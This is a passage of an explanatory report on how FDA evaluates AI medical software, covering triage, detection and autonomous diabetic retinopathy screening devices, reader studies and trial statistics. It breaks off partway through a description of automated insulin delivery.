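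Viz.ai did not measure whether patients recovered better, relying instead on published research, including an estimate that each minute saved before treatment gives a stroke patient an average of 4.2 more days of healthy life. FDA noted that the software only notifies the specialist, and that the local health system still has to get the patient into an operating room. An alert that arrives 51 minutes earlier would help little at a hospital with no specialist available.

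### A later triage device for mammograms

On March 8, 2019, FDA cleared CureMetrix's cmTriage, which flags screening mammograms that look suspicious, through a 510(k) (K183285) with ContaCT as its predicate. ContaCT examines a different organ and is used in emergency care rather than routine screening. The two products also notify people differently, since cmTriage adds the word "Suspicious" to a column in the radiologist's worklist and sends no alert. FDA still found them substantially equivalent. Both have the same basic purpose, to help a clinician decide what to look at first.

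CureMetrix tested its software on 1,255 past mammograms, of which 400 showed cancers confirmed by biopsy and 855 were normal after two years of follow-up. According to Innolitics, sensitivity was 86.9% and specificity was 88.5%. The company compared these figures with radiologist benchmarks from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US research network. That comparison is weaker than having radiologists read the same 1,255 mammograms, because the benchmarks come from different women.

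Almost a third of the test mammograms showed cancer, a far larger share than in screening. An enriched test set like this lets researchers estimate sensitivity without collecting a very large number of normal exams, but it makes the flags look more reliable than they will be in practice. About 78% of the flagged test exams had cancer. If 5 of every 1,000 women screened had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 4 correct flags and 114 false ones per 1,000 women, so fewer than 4% of flags would be correct.

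The time evidence for cmTriage is also harder to interpret than ContaCT's. The software took an average of 3.35 minutes to process an exam, but this does not include the wait for a radiologist to read it. Each radiologist decides whether to sort the worklist by the software's flag, and those who do not will read exams in the same order as before.

Reordering a queue can also delay other patients, a risk that FDA listed when it created the device type. Suppose ten exams are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. If the radiologist moves the last exam to the front, it gets read 54 minutes sooner, and the other nine patients each wait six minutes longer. The total wait is the same, so the benefit depends entirely on whether the flagged patient is the urgent one. If the software missed a cancer in one of the other nine, that patient waits six minutes longer than she would have without it.

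A delay of a few minutes matters little in breast screening, but it could matter in an emergency department where software reorders head scans. ContaCT mostly avoids such delays because it brings in a specialist through a separate route. A comparison limited to correctly flagged patients, such as the 44 in Viz.ai's, cannot detect delays to other patients.

### Detection and diagnosis software

Detection software does more than triage software because it directs the clinician's attention to part of an image. FDA calls this type of software a "medical image analyzer." The category covers software that looks for breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound, lung nodules on X-rays and tooth decay on dental X-rays. The clinician still interprets the whole image, including the parts the software did not mark.

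FDA moved this type from Class III to Class II in January 2020. The agency had proposed the change in June 2018 and received only two comments. Some similar software, including programs that mark findings on CT scans of the colon and lungs, falls under a different regulation, for systems that manage and process images. FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* covers that group.

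Diagnosis software characterizes a lesion that someone has already identified. Its legal definition (eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*) leaves diagnosis and patient management to the clinician. FDA classified this type of software on July 19, 2017, when it granted the De Novo request for QuantX, which analyzes breast MRI scans (FDA, 2020). A radiologist may use QuantX's output to help decide whether to recommend a biopsy of a known lesion.

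Combined software assists with both detection and diagnosis. Innolitics' *QDQ · Radiological Computer Assisted Detection/Diagnosis Software For Lesions Suspicious For Cancer* reproduces its definition, which covers fractures, lesions and other disease-specific findings. FDA authorized the first such device, OsteoDetect, through De Novo in 2018. It marks wrist fractures on X-rays.

The special controls for all three types require tests of the algorithm alone and evidence that the software improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. For combined software, the readers in the study must resemble the intended users in training and experience. A maker selling a fracture detector to emergency physicians therefore could not rely on a study of specialist radiologists, who might gain less from the detector.

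A new reader study is not always necessary. The regulations for detection software and for combined software also mention standalone tests and side-by-side comparisons, so a maker whose product closely resembles its predicate may be able to use those instead. But the results must still support the claim that clinicians benefit.

### How a reader study works

Radiologists disagree with one another, and the same software can help one radiologist more than another, so a study with a single reader could not separate the effect of the software from that reader's habits. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, health authorities therefore often expect a "fully crossed" multi-reader, multi-case study, in which every reader interprets every case both with and without the software.

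A study of the Score version of the collapsed-lung program, which estimates how likely a marked area is to be a collapse, might run as follows:

1. **Choose the cases.** The maker collects 200 chest X-rays that it did not use to develop the algorithm, 100 with a collapsed lung and 100 without. It tries to include small and large collapses, different X-ray machines and patients with other lung diseases.
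2. **Set the reference standard.** Experts who will not take part as readers decide which patients had a collapsed lung, using CT scans where possible. They do not see the software's output.
3. **Recruit the readers.** Twelve radiologists with varied experience take part.
4. **Read every case twice.** Each radiologist interprets all 200 X-rays in both conditions, for a total of 4,800 readings. Several weeks pass between the two sessions so that the radiologists forget the cases, and half of them start with the software.
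5. **Record a score.** For each X-ray, the radiologist gives a number from 0 to 100 for how likely a collapsed lung is.
6. **Compare the two conditions.** The maker calculates each radiologist's accuracy with and without the software, then averages the differences.

In another common design, each radiologist reads the X-ray without the software, records a score, then immediately turns on the software and may revise the score. This design takes less time and suits software that clinicians will consult only after their own reading. It is less suitable if clinicians will see the software's marks from the start, because the marks may then affect where they look.

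The usual measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. The curve shows how sensitivity and specificity trade off at each possible cutoff on the 0-to-100 scale, and the area under it summarizes this trade-off in one number.

The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

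Suppose a radiologist gives two patients with collapsed lungs scores of 80 and 40, and three patients without them scores of 60, 30 and 10. That makes six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the radiologist raises the 40 to 65 after seeing the software's output, the sick patient has the higher score in all six pairs and the AUC becomes 1.0.

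Researchers can also calculate AUC from an algorithm's own scores. ContaCT had an AUC of 0.91 and cmTriage 0.951, but neither number measures how well a clinician performs with the software.

For the whole study, the main result is the average change across the readers:

Average change = the sum of (AUC with software − AUC without software) for all readers, divided by the number of readers

A different 12 radiologists or a different 200 patients would have given a somewhat different result, so the statistical comparison has to allow for both sources of chance. The 4,800 readings are not independent, because they come from the same few people looking at the same X-rays. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval much too narrow. Statisticians therefore use methods that estimate both kinds of variation together.

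If the average AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval for the change of 0.01 to 0.09, the study would support the claim that the software helps. With fewer or more varied readers, the same rise might have an interval of −0.02 to 0.12, and the maker could not rule out that the software made no difference or did slight harm.

A higher AUC does not always change what happens to patients. Suppose a radiologist recommends treatment only when the score exceeds 50, and the software raises the scores of several patients with collapsed lungs from 10 to 40. The AUC may rise even though the radiologist still sends those patients home. Sensitivity and specificity at the cutoff clinicians use are therefore at least as important as the AUC.

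### What a reader study leaves out

Half of the X-rays in the imagined study show a collapsed lung, compared with perhaps 5% on a hospital ward. The maker can correct the predictive value for this difference with arithmetic, as in the mammography example, but the effect on readers' behavior is harder to correct. Readers who have just found disease in every second image may search harder, or be quicker to call a doubtful shadow abnormal, than they would after 30 normal images in a row.

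The results also depend on which cases the maker chooses. Radiologists and the software will both do well on obvious collapses and healthy lungs. Patients with scarred lungs, poor images or several diseases at once are harder, so a fair test needs enough of them to show whether the software still helps. The special controls call for makers to break down the results by such factors.

The readers also know they are in an experiment. Their decisions do not affect a patient, no urgent calls interrupt them, and they usually have less of the patient's history than they would at work. On a busy night shift, a radiologist might ignore the software or rely on it more than in the study. The study cannot show which, although experiments on automation bias address part of the question.

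An average can also hide differences between readers. If inexperienced readers improve by 0.10 and specialists get slightly worse, the average may still look good, even though the product would not help a hospital staffed by specialists. Makers can report results for each reader or group, but a study with 12 readers provides little evidence about any one group.

The most important missing evidence is what happens to patients afterward. A radiologist who finds more collapsed lungs will probably help some people, but some small collapses heal without treatment, and finding them may lead to unnecessary procedures. In breast screening, extra detections can mean earlier treatment or more biopsies of harmless lesions. A reader study ends when the radiologist records an answer, so it cannot show whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

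Even so, a reader study is much better evidence for assistive software than a test of the algorithm alone, because only a test with clinicians can measure how much the software helps them. A less accurate algorithm that catches cases radiologists miss can help much more than one with 95% sensitivity that finds only the cases they already catch.

### Software that flags heart conditions

FDA has also created a notification type for cardiology. The first product was Viz HCM, from the maker of ContaCT. It analyzes electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reported that FDA's order putting the type into regulation took effect on September 11, 2026, although the classification had applied since August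 3, 2023.

Competitors did not have to wait for that order. Innolitics' *QYE · Reduced Ejection Fraction Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists five cleared devices for a heart that pumps too weakly. Innolitics' *SAT · Pulmonary Hypertension Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* lists two for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, one of which FDA cleared in March 2026.

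FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* defines a device type that covers machine-learning software that uses noninvasive measurements from routine care to suggest that a patient may have a particular cardiovascular condition. The output is a reason for further testing, not a diagnosis. The type excludes software that detects arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms.

Viz HCM can influence care more than ContaCT does, although both are described as "notification" software. A radiologist would have read the stroke patient's scan anyway, and ContaCT only gets a specialist involved sooner. Viz HCM can flag someone whom no doctor suspected of having heart disease, and that person may then undergo tests they would not otherwise have had.

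Viz.ai tested the software on 3,196 past ECGs from three Massachusetts hospitals, 291 of them from patients with the condition. The software missed 92 of these 291 (68.4% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 25 of the other 2,905 (99.1% specificity).

About 89% of the software's flags in this enriched test set were correct. According to FDA's summary, only 13.7% would be correct in a population where 0.2% of people have the condition. Among 100,000 people in that population, the software would find about 137 of the 200 with the condition, miss 63 and wrongly flag roughly 860.

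FDA considered this acceptable because follow-up tests carry little risk and the disease is hard to diagnose. It named missed cases as the primary risk and wrote that the high specificity addressed this risk. It does not, because specificity does not measure how many sick patients the software misses. A better defense is that a missed patient would not have been flagged without the software either. This holds only if clinicians do not treat a missing flag as reassurance, and the special controls require a warning against doing so.

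The reference standard may have labeled some sick patients as healthy. One cardiologist reviewed each patient's chart and any available heart images, and a second cardiologist checked only 60 cases. When no images existed, the first cardiologist counted a patient as healthy if the chart did not mention the disease. But the software is meant to find people whose disease nobody has noticed, and their charts would not mention it. Some of the 25 flags counted as false may therefore have been correct, and some patients the software appeared to clear correctly may have had the disease.

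Sensitivity also varied between groups. It was 75.0% in men and 61.2% in women, and ranged from 57.5% at one hospital to 73.9% at another. Only 31 of the patients with the disease were Black, and only 7 were Hispanic. The software detected the disease in all 7 of those Hispanic patients, but that is too few to say much about its accuracy in that group.

FDA's special controls for the type now require test data from at least three "geographically diverse" sites that supplied no training data. Two of Viz.ai's three sites were in the Boston area and the third was in nearby Salem. The hospitals differed in their patients, but calling them geographically diverse is generous, and other makers may reasonably ask how far apart their sites need to be.

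Viz.ai did not need a reader study, but it ran a usability study in which 16 clinicians worked through two scenarios. All of them understood that the flag was not a diagnosis, and 15 noticed it and opened the ECG. This is useful evidence that clinicians can understand the screen, but it does not show how often they would order a follow-up test or whether they would keep responding after dozens of false flags.

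### Testing the clinician and the software together

Each set of special controls applies to one device type. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) is more general. It describes what makers should submit for AI devices in 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval applications. According to the draft, validation includes checking that a device meets its technical specifications and ensuring that it works safely and effectively "as utilized by users."

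In FDA's framework, performance validation tests whether a device gives reliable results in its intended patients. Human factors validation, or a less formal usability evaluation, tests whether the intended users can receive, understand, interpret and apply the device's information correctly.

The Score version of the collapsed-lung program shows why a maker might need both a usability test and a reader study. Suppose it displays "70%" beside a marked area, meaning a 70% chance of a collapsed lung. Some physicians might think that 70% of the lung has collapsed. A standalone test would miss this problem, and a reader study might show disappointing results without revealing the cause. A usability test could expose the misunderstanding in an afternoon, but it could not measure how much accuracy improves once the maker fixes the label.

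The draft also asks makers to report results for relevant groups of patients, because good overall accuracy can hide poor accuracy in one of them. FDA worries that an AI model may learn a pattern unrelated to the disease. If most of the sick patients in the training data came from one hospital, for example, the model might learn to recognize that hospital's equipment. Testing on more patients from the same hospital would not reveal the mistake. Partly for this reason, FDA suggests at least three geographically diverse US sites, and it may expect a larger share of US data than for a conventional device.

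Makers should also identify which version of the model they tested and explain any differences from the version they plan to sell. FDA wants to prevent a maker from adjusting a model after seeing the test results and then presenting those results as independent evidence. Even a small change to the cutoff could raise sensitivity on the test cases without improving it for new patients.

None of this requires a reader study for every device. Under the draft, FDA will base the specific tests on risk and may make device-specific recommendations. A maker of triage software could still argue that standalone accuracy and time savings are enough. That argument is harder to make if clinicians are likely to treat an unflagged scan as normal, because the software then affects their judgment in a way that its intended use does not describe.

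As of October 2, 2026, FDA had not finalized the guidance, but finishing it was among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Unlike guidance, the special controls for each device type are binding, so a maker of detection software has to show improved reader performance regardless of the final guidance.

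## Prospective trials of software that diagnoses without a clinician

A reader study measures how well clinicians read images, so it can't be used to test software that works without a clinician. The software's answer is the result the patient gets, and the maker has to show how accurate that answer is in ordinary clinics, with images taken by the usual staff. The maker of IDx-DR, the first device of this kind, ran a prospective trial, enrolling patients and testing them as they came in rather than running the software on old images. The makers of later competing devices also ran prospective trials.

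### What IDx-DR does

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina. More than 24,000 people in the United States lose some vision to it each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended.

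FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives the intended use. Health care providers use the software to "automatically detect more than mild diabetic retinopathy" in adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It works with one camera model, the Topcon NW400. An exam runs as follows:

1. A member of staff takes two photographs of each retina, one centered on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and one on the macula, the area of sharpest vision.
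2. The software checks the quality of the photographs and tells the operator if any need retaking.
3. Separate detectors look for tiny bulges in the vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits, and another algorithm combines their outputs.
4. Within seconds, the clinic receives one result for the patient.

Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy* gives the wording of the two possible results. A positive result reads "more than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional." A negative result includes an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. If the photographs remain unreadable, the patient gets neither result, and under the label the provider should retest at once or refer the patient.

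The dividing line follows eye doctors' guidelines, which recommend checking people with no or mild retinopathy yearly and evaluating anyone with a more severe form for possible treatment.

IDx-DR falls in the least autonomous of the American Medical Association's three autonomous levels because a physician still orders the test and makes the referral. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) says the software identifies people who need to see a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis. The article also reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which it calls exceptional.

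### Why FDA put it in Class II

IDx filed its De Novo request on January 12, 2018, and FDA granted it 89 days later, which is fast for a De Novo. FDA had given the product Breakthrough designation (University of Iowa, 2018) and had advised IDx on the design of the trial before it began.

FDA named three main risks and matched each with controls.

| Risk | What could happen | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
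| False positive | An unnecessary visit to an eye specialist | Clinical and software testing, and a protocol for later changes |
| False negative | Delayed diagnosis and treatment | The same, plus warnings on the label |
| Poor photographs | No result | Operator training, usability testing and labeling |

The FDA judged the risk from false positives small because people with diabetes should see an eye specialist every year anyway. It took false negatives more seriously but noted that retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch what an earlier one missed. Patients would also continue to see their eye doctor for other conditions.

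FDA counted better access to screening as the main benefit of IDx-DR, and the people who gain most are those who do not see an eye doctor. They are also the least likely to have a missed case caught at a regular exam, which weakens the argument that regular exams will catch the cases the device misses. A better defense is that these people would otherwise have had no exam at all. That defense fails for anyone whose negative result leads them to skip an eye appointment they would have kept, and the trial did not measure how many people do that.

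The special controls are in 21 CFR 886.1100, which FDA wrote into regulation in January 2022. The text in the eCFR requires:

- clinical tests, under the expected conditions of use, that report sensitivity, specificity and predictive values with confidence intervals
- data on how much the results vary with the operator and the camera
- a training program for taking good images, and a usability test of whether the training works
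- a protocol describing which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness
- warnings that the result is "a screening diagnosis only" and that follow-up care is critical

The regulation defines the device type as prescription software that evaluates eye images "for diagnostic screening." It sets no minimum accuracy and does not mention autonomy. The absence of a clinician is evident only from the tests it requires, which measure the accuracy of the software and its operator but not of a clinician reading the images.

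### The 900-patient trial

Between January and July 2017, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults at 10 US primary-care practices. IDx paid for the trial. To keep the company from influencing the results, an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and blocked IDx's access to it until the data were final.

The camera operators were existing staff at the practices, none of whom had photographed an eye before. They received four hours of training and no further help. If three attempts failed to produce usable photographs, the operators gave the patient drops to widen the pupils and tried up to three more times. About 24% of patients needed the drops.

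A certified photographer then took a second set of images of each patient's eyes with a different camera. These images were in stereo, covered more than twice as much of the retina as the first set, and included optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows swelling in cross-section. Three readers at a specialist center in Wisconsin graded the photographs without seeing the software's results, and their majority view became the reference standard. A patient counted as diseased if either eye had swelling of the macula or more than mild retinopathy.

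Of the 900 people, 892 completed the procedures. The reading center could not grade 40 of them, and IDx-DR gave no result for another 33, which left 819.

| | Diseased | Not diseased |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR positive | 173 | 65 |
| IDx-DR negative | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

Sensitivity was 87.4% (173/198) and specificity was 89.5% (556/621). The software flagged everyone with the more severe grades of retinopathy, including the 16 people with the most advanced form, but it missed 3 of the 19 people in whom OCT showed swelling at the center of the macula.

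An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the ten-point drop to the tougher reference standard, novice photographers and less selected patients. The drop is a good measure of how much a standalone test on old images can overstate a product's performance.

The trial did not compare IDx-DR with eye doctors examining the same patients. The paper cites earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked into the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, judged by the same grading standard. Because those studies involved different patients, they suggest but do not show that IDx-DR is competitive with a routine exam.

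### Why the published figures differ from FDA's

The main figures in the journal article are a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, while those in FDA's summary are 87.4% and 89.5%. Both sets come from the same 819 people, but FDA's figures are simple fractions and the article's come from a statistical model.

The specificity figures differ because the researchers changed their recruitment partway through the trial. They began recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar to be sure of finding enough disease to estimate sensitivity, which also changed the mix of people without the disease. The model estimates what specificity would have been without the targeted recruitment, a correction the researchers had planned in advance. FDA's summary also gives the corrected figure, 90.7%, which is probably the better guide for a clinic with ordinary patients.

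IDx set the trial's targets at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and both results were higher. But to pass its formal statistical test, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. It passed comfortably. The lower confidence bound for sensitivity was 81.1%, so the true sensitivity could still be a few points below the 85% target.

The share of diseased patients who get a referral also depends on what clinic staff do when images are unreadable. FDA's summary gives the number of people without a usable result as 33 in one place and 38 in another. The article uses 33, which fits the other totals, and reports that 10 of them had the disease. If a clinic refers everyone with unreadable images, as the label allows, 183 of 208 diseased patients get a referral (88%), compared with 173 (83%) if it sends those people home.

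### How many referrals are correct

In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct. The figure would be lower in most clinics, because 24% of the trial's participants had the disease, a larger share than most clinics see. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients and 10% had the disease, software with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90% would produce 87 true positives and 90 false positives, so only about 49% of positive results would be correct.

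| | Diseased (100) | Not diseased (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 87 | 90 | 177 |
| Told to rescreen in a year | 13 | 810 | 823 |

Only 87 of the 177 referrals, or 49%, are correct. A negative result is much more reliable, since 810 of 823 (98%) are correct.

This is a reasonable tradeoff for screening. With the software, the clinic sends 177 patients to a specialist instead of all 1,000, but misses 13 of the 100 who need one. The tradeoff would look much worse if a positive result led straight to laser treatment, because 90 people would get treatment they didn't need.

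### EyeArt, AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists eight authorizations of this type from four companies up to July 2026. IDx-DR's was the only De Novo. The other seven were 510(k)s, some for new versions of the same product.

Eyenuk designed its EyeArt trial to support a De Novo request and started it before IDx-DR was on the market. After FDA authorized IDx-DR, Eyenuk used the trial data in its 2020 510(k) instead. According to Innolitics' copy of the 510(k) summary, the company narrowed its trial population to match the predicate, IDx-DR. It analyzed 655 of the 942 people who consented, excluding, among others, 122 enrolled at retina specialists' clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy. Unlike IDx-DR, EyeArt gives a separate result for retinopathy that threatens vision and reports on each eye instead of each patient. FDA accepted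 that neither difference changed the intended use.

FDA cleared AEYE Health's AEYE-DS in November 2022, also with IDx-DR as the predicate. AEYE-DS needs only one photograph per eye. The newest case is iHealthScreen's iPredict-DR, which FDA cleared on July 2, 2026, with a later version of IDx-DR as the predicate (FDA, 2026).

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS | iPredict-DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized | 2018, De Novo | 2020, 510(k) | 2022, 510(k) | 2026, 510(k) |
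| People analyzed | 819 | 655 | 462 | 871 |
| Result counted per | Patient | Eye | Patient | Patient |
| Sensitivity | 87.4% | 92.9–100% | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| Specificity | 89.5% | 85.2–92.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Readable images | 96% | 97–99% | 99% | 99% |
| Share diseased | 24% | 11–19% | 12% | 25% |
| Positive results that were correct | 73% | 46–65% | 60% | 77% |

EyeArt's ranges cover four groups of participants, divided by type of clinic and recruitment method. Its perfect score comes from the smallest group, which had 45 primary-care patients and 11 diseased eyes, and the score's confidence interval extends down to 74%. In the group from general eye clinics where 10.5% of eyes were diseased, 46% of positive results were correct, close to the 49% in the worked example.

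A product also looks more specific when a trial reports results per eye instead of per patient, because a healthy patient gets a wrong referral if the software flags either eye. If specificity were 86% per eye and errors in the two eyes were unrelated, specificity per patient would be 74% (0.86 × 0.86). In practice, errors in a patient's two eyes tend to occur together, so the per-patient figure would be between 74% and 86%.

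Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for AEYE Health, present AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, with 93% sensitivity against 87%. The AEYE-DS figure comes from only 57 patients with the disease, 53 of whom the software detected, and its confidence interval of 83% to 97% includes IDx-DR's result. The paper's total of "over 1,200 patients" across three trials counts 317 people twice because they had their eyes photographed with both a desktop and a handheld camera. The practical advantages are better supported. About 88% of patients in the main AEYE-DS trial needed no dilating drops, compared with 76% for IDx-DR.

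AEYE Health set itself a harder test. According to Innolitics, the lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and they were 83.3% and 88.2%. IDx-DR's lower bounds, 81.1% and 86.5%, would have narrowly missed both goals. Four years later, iPredict-DR's lower bound for sensitivity was 80.3%, which would also have missed the sensitivity goal. The maker of a 510(k) device has to match its predicate, and IDx-DR remains available as a predicate even if later devices are more accurate, so the route does not push accuracy upward over time.

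FDA's authorizations name particular cameras, with good reason, because a maker cannot assume that results from one camera apply to another. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a trial of a successor to IDx-DR with a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, with less contrast. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report that the system's sensitivity was 81% and its specificity 82%. A change of camera does not always reduce accuracy, since AEYE-DS lost little or none when it moved to a different handheld camera.

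### Randomized trials and follow-up care

An accuracy trial ends when the software gives its result. That result can save a patient's sight only if the patient then sees a specialist and gets treatment. Randomized trials have tested the first step, seeing a specialist.

Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes to one of two groups. One group had an IDx-DR exam during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The other got a referral to an eye doctor, along with scripted advice on why the exam mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the second. (FDA has not cleared the software for people under 22.)

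The 100% result is unsurprising because those patients were already in the building. The comparison group's result is more informative. Nearly four in five did not go to an eye doctor, even with extra encouragement.

Of the 81 people screened by software, 25 had a positive result, and 16 of those 25 (64%) saw an eye specialist. In the comparison group, 18 of 82 people (22%) saw one. The paper compares these percentages and concludes that the software increases follow-up, but the 64% leaves out everyone in the software group who did not have a positive result. When they are included, 16 of 81 people (20%) saw a specialist. The software therefore did not send more people to specialists, but the people it sent were more likely to need one, since none of the 18 in the comparison group turned out to have the disease.

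That benefit came with false alarms. A retina specialist who reviewed the images found that the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. If the review covered all 81 people, about 15 of the 25 positive results were false.

A trial in Rwanda tested the effect of immediate results more directly. Software screened 827 people with diabetes and found 275 who needed a referral, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025). Researchers then randomly assigned these 275 to hear the result immediately or to wait for a human grader. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to their referral appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (p = 0.048). This comparison is cleaner than the American one because everyone in both groups had a positive result. It suggests that telling patients immediately modestly increases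 attendance. A human grader who could answer within minutes might achieve the same, but few clinics have one.

Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, combined these two trials with four non-randomized studies and estimated that screening by software raised the odds of attending an appointment by 89%. I would not rely on the exact number because the analysis mixes attendance at screening with attendance after a positive result. Its overall odds ratio of 1.89 is also lower than the separate ratios for adults (2.75) and young people (11.06), while an ordinary average would fall between them.

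*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial* (Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues, 2023) found that specialist clinics completed more work with the software. None of these trials measured whether patients kept more of their sight.

Any benefit also depends on clinics using the software. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues say that IDx-DR and EyeArt together accounted for less than 0.1% of US diabetic eye screenings several years after authorization. They blame slow exams, the need for eye drops and bulky cameras, problems their own product is meant to fix. IDx-DR's manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have the system. Both claims could be true if most of those clinics rarely use it.

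### Why autonomy came first in eye screening

The task is unusually narrow. Everyone tested has a diabetes diagnosis, the photographs are standardized, and the software gives a single yes-or-no result. Researchers had also agreed, over decades, on how to grade retinopathy, so IDx could test its software against a reference standard that eye doctors already trusted.

Software that checks for only one disease can miss signs of others. In the IDx-DR trial, the reading center noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people, and the software did not flag 6 of them. An eye doctor looking for retinopathy might have noticed the enlarged cup. FDA dealt with this through the label, which warns that IDx-DR does not screen for glaucoma or any other disease.

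Answering a narrow question is not enough for software to diagnose without a clinician. Software that judges whether a skin lesion might be melanoma also answers one question about one image. In March 2026, FDA moved two kinds of melanoma-detection device from Class III to Class II, but only for use as an aid to trained physicians (FDA, 2026). A missed melanoma can spread before the next check, whereas most missed retinopathy will still be treatable a year later.

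After a positive result, IDx-DR refers the patient to a specialist, who examines the eye before treating anything, so only negative results go unchecked by a human.

The shortage of specialists probably mattered most. In a primary-care office, the usual alternative to the software is a referral that many patients never act on. FDA was therefore comparing IDx-DR with patchy screening, which makes a sensitivity of 87% look good. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan, software with the same sensitivity could perform worse than the radiologist it replaced.

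### Chest X-rays

Europe has allowed radiology software more autonomy than the United States has. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, the certification needed to sell a device in the European Union, for ChestLink. The software issues final reports by itself on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality, and passes the rest to a radiologist.

FDA does not appear to have authorized a product comparable to ChestLink. ChestLink would not fit the triage, detection or diagnosis device types, which leave the reading to a clinician, so its maker would probably need a De Novo grant or premarket approval.

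ChestLink resembles IDx-DR in that a human sees every positive result and nobody checks the negatives. But a negative from ChestLink means the whole image is normal, whereas one from IDx-DR rules out a single disease, so ChestLink's maker has to show that the software rarely misses a tumor, a collapsed lung, a broken rib or any of dozens of other findings. If software misses none of 300 patients with a particular disease, the maker can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1% of such cases. For a disease present in one of every 1,000 X-rays, a prospective trial would need roughly 300,000 patients to find those 300.

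*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested ChestLink on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images, a sensitivity of 99.1%. Reaching that sensitivity meant flagging most of the normal images too, and it cleared only 120 of 429. A hospital with similar patients could have automated about 8% of its chest X-ray reports. Of the 130 images the software cleared, 10 were abnormal, or one in 13, though this share would be lower in a clinic where most X-rays are normal.

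Developers argue that radiologists spend much of their time confirming that healthy people are healthy, and that automating the reports for these people would free radiologists for difficult cases and shorten the wait for results. They can also point out that radiologists miss abnormalities. In the Danish study, the original radiology reports mentioned an abnormality in only 72% of the abnormal images, although radiologists may have left out some findings because they already knew about them or considered them unimportant.

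The American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America took the opposite view in a 2020 letter to FDA. They doubted that the agency could give reasonable assurance of the safety of autonomous imaging software without more rigorous testing and closer surveillance after sale. Radiologists, like developers, have a financial interest in the answer, but their argument for closer surveillance is strong. When a radiologist reads every image, someone may notice that the software has started to miss things, perhaps after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine. Once the software clears images as normal on its own, a missed tumor may go unnoticed until the patient returns with symptoms. A hospital could have radiologists recheck a random sample of the cleared images, though this would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

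## Evidence for software that directs or delivers treatment

IDx-DR leaves treatment to a specialist, but when software controls an insulin pump, no specialist reviews each dose. The software recalculates the dose every few minutes, and the pump delivers the insulin even while the patient is asleep. Agler, a deputy office director at FDA, writes in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026) that one of the new risks of autonomy is that a device may carry out a mistake before anyone can interrupt it.

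Insulin dosing shows how FDA handles this risk, because mistakes in either direction are dangerous. Too much insulin can cause severe hypoglycemia (low blood sugar), in which a person may lose consciousness, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acid in the blood that can be fatal.

### How automated insulin delivery works

SmartAdjust, made by Insulet, is the controller in the Omnipod 5 pump. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for it describes a repeating cycle:

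1. A sensor under the skin measures glucose and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The software predicts where glucose is heading.
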